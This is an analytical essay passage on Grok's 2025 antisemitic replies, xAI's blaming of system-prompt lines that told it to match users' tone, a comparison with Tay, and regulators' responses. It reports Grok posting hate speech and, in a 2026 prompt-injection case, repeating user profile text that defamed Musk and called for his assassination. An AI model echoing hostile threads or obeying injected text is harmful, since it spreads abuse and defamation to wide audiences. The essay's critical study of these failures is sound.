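xAI wrote that these lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its "core values". They also made it reinforce whatever leanings users had shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. The company apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt, not the underlying model, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In a statement quoted in The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology*, xAI said it had removed the old code and "refactored the entire system".

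Critics thought this blamed users too much. The historian Angus Johnston called the claim that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified". The Decoder noted that some antisemitic comments appeared in threads without clear prompting. According to NPR, Grok made the remark about the surname first in the Steinberg thread, and users' questions then prompted the rest. That looks more like the instigator effect than agreement with somebody's hate speech.

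When a thread contained no slurs, copying its tone can't explain why Grok used one. The instruction to offend people might explain it, as might the model's training. Czopek concludes that Grok's instructions and the material it draws on, which includes posts from X, probably both played a role. Reporters found that Grok 4, which xAI released the same week, seemed to look up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. xAI did not address this in its explanation.

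It is also not certain which instruction was responsible. Journalists pointed to the published line about politically incorrect claims, while xAI blamed three other passages. xAI removed one passage at a time and repeated the same messages, which was the right method because it can isolate a cause. But its statement did not include the results, so outsiders could not check how much each passage contributed.

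The critics are right to hold xAI responsible even if its account is entirely accurate. Its staff wrote the sentence about offending people and decided that a chatbot on a network full of abuse should match the tone of the posts it reads. Users may have provoked some of the replies, but xAI had told Grok to respond in kind.

### Why this resembled Tay without any retraining

To an onlooker, Grok's bad day looked like Tay's. A chatbot on a social network met hostile users and was soon posting Nazi slogans. But neither xAI nor its critics needed retraining to explain it. Grok's model computes the probability of each next word from its input:

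$$P(w\mid s,\,p_1,\ldots,p_n,\,r_1\ldots r_{t-1})$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the posts in the thread, and the $r$ terms are the words of the reply so far. A hateful post changes the input and can make a hateful reply more likely, while the parameters stay the same. An instruction in $s$ to match the tone of the thread strengthens this effect.

Grok's public replies become posts in the thread, so they are part of its input the next time someone tags it there. One remark about a surname can therefore lead to a worse answer when a user asks what the remark meant. Other people see the result and may ask nastier questions, as they did with Tay, so the chatbot can seem to be learning from the crowd.

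Asking the same neutral question in a new thread can separate these explanations. If the answer is normal, the hostility came from the old thread. If the answer is also hostile, the cause is something all conversations share, such as the system prompt, the model or a common memory.

When posts in one thread cause a chatbot's offensive replies, the problem ends once people stop replying there or the company deletes the posts. A fault in the system prompt affects every conversation until the operator edits the prompt, which takes minutes once someone has found the line. Neither fix removes screenshots of the replies. Because xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X, hateful replies left online could also enter a later model's training data, where they would be much harder to remove.

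### Grok in 2026 and the response of regulators

Grok continued to post offensive material after these fixes. In March 2026, X was investigating "hate-filled, racist posts" that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to a Sky News report cited in Reuters' *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the video that accompanied the report.

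In August 2026 users got Grok to post text from their profiles. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reported that the posts included a baseless accusation that Musk watched child abuse material and a call for his assassination. Grok's later explanation was a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in text that a model should treat only as information. The explanation is plausible, but a chatbot's account of its own failure is poor evidence of the cause because it is generated text like any other.

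This case is closest to Tay's repeat function, because users supplied the words and the chatbot gave them a larger audience. The target was one powerful man, so the case is an example of toxicity and has little to do with group fairness. Users could have exploited the same weakness to publish a slur. The weakness should be easier to fix than a prejudice in the model, since xAI could stop Grok from repeating profile text or check each post before it appears. The hate speech check that xAI announced in July 2025 evidently did not stop a call for murder, perhaps because such a call isn't hate speech.

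Governments began to respond in July 2025. Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026), a collection of its reports on Grok, describes an investigation by Ankara's chief prosecutor into insults and profanity in Grok's replies. Poland sent its concerns to the European Commission. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the Commission took these concerns extremely seriously, and that the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, required X to assess and reduce Grok's possible risks to fundamental rights.

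That duty suits a chatbot like Grok better than a rule about training data would. X has to consider the risk of hateful posts whether they come from the model's parameters, a line in the system prompt or a stranger's profile. But the duty applies to Grok because Grok posts on a very large platform. A private assistant that remembers a manager's prejudices produces no public post for a regulator to find.
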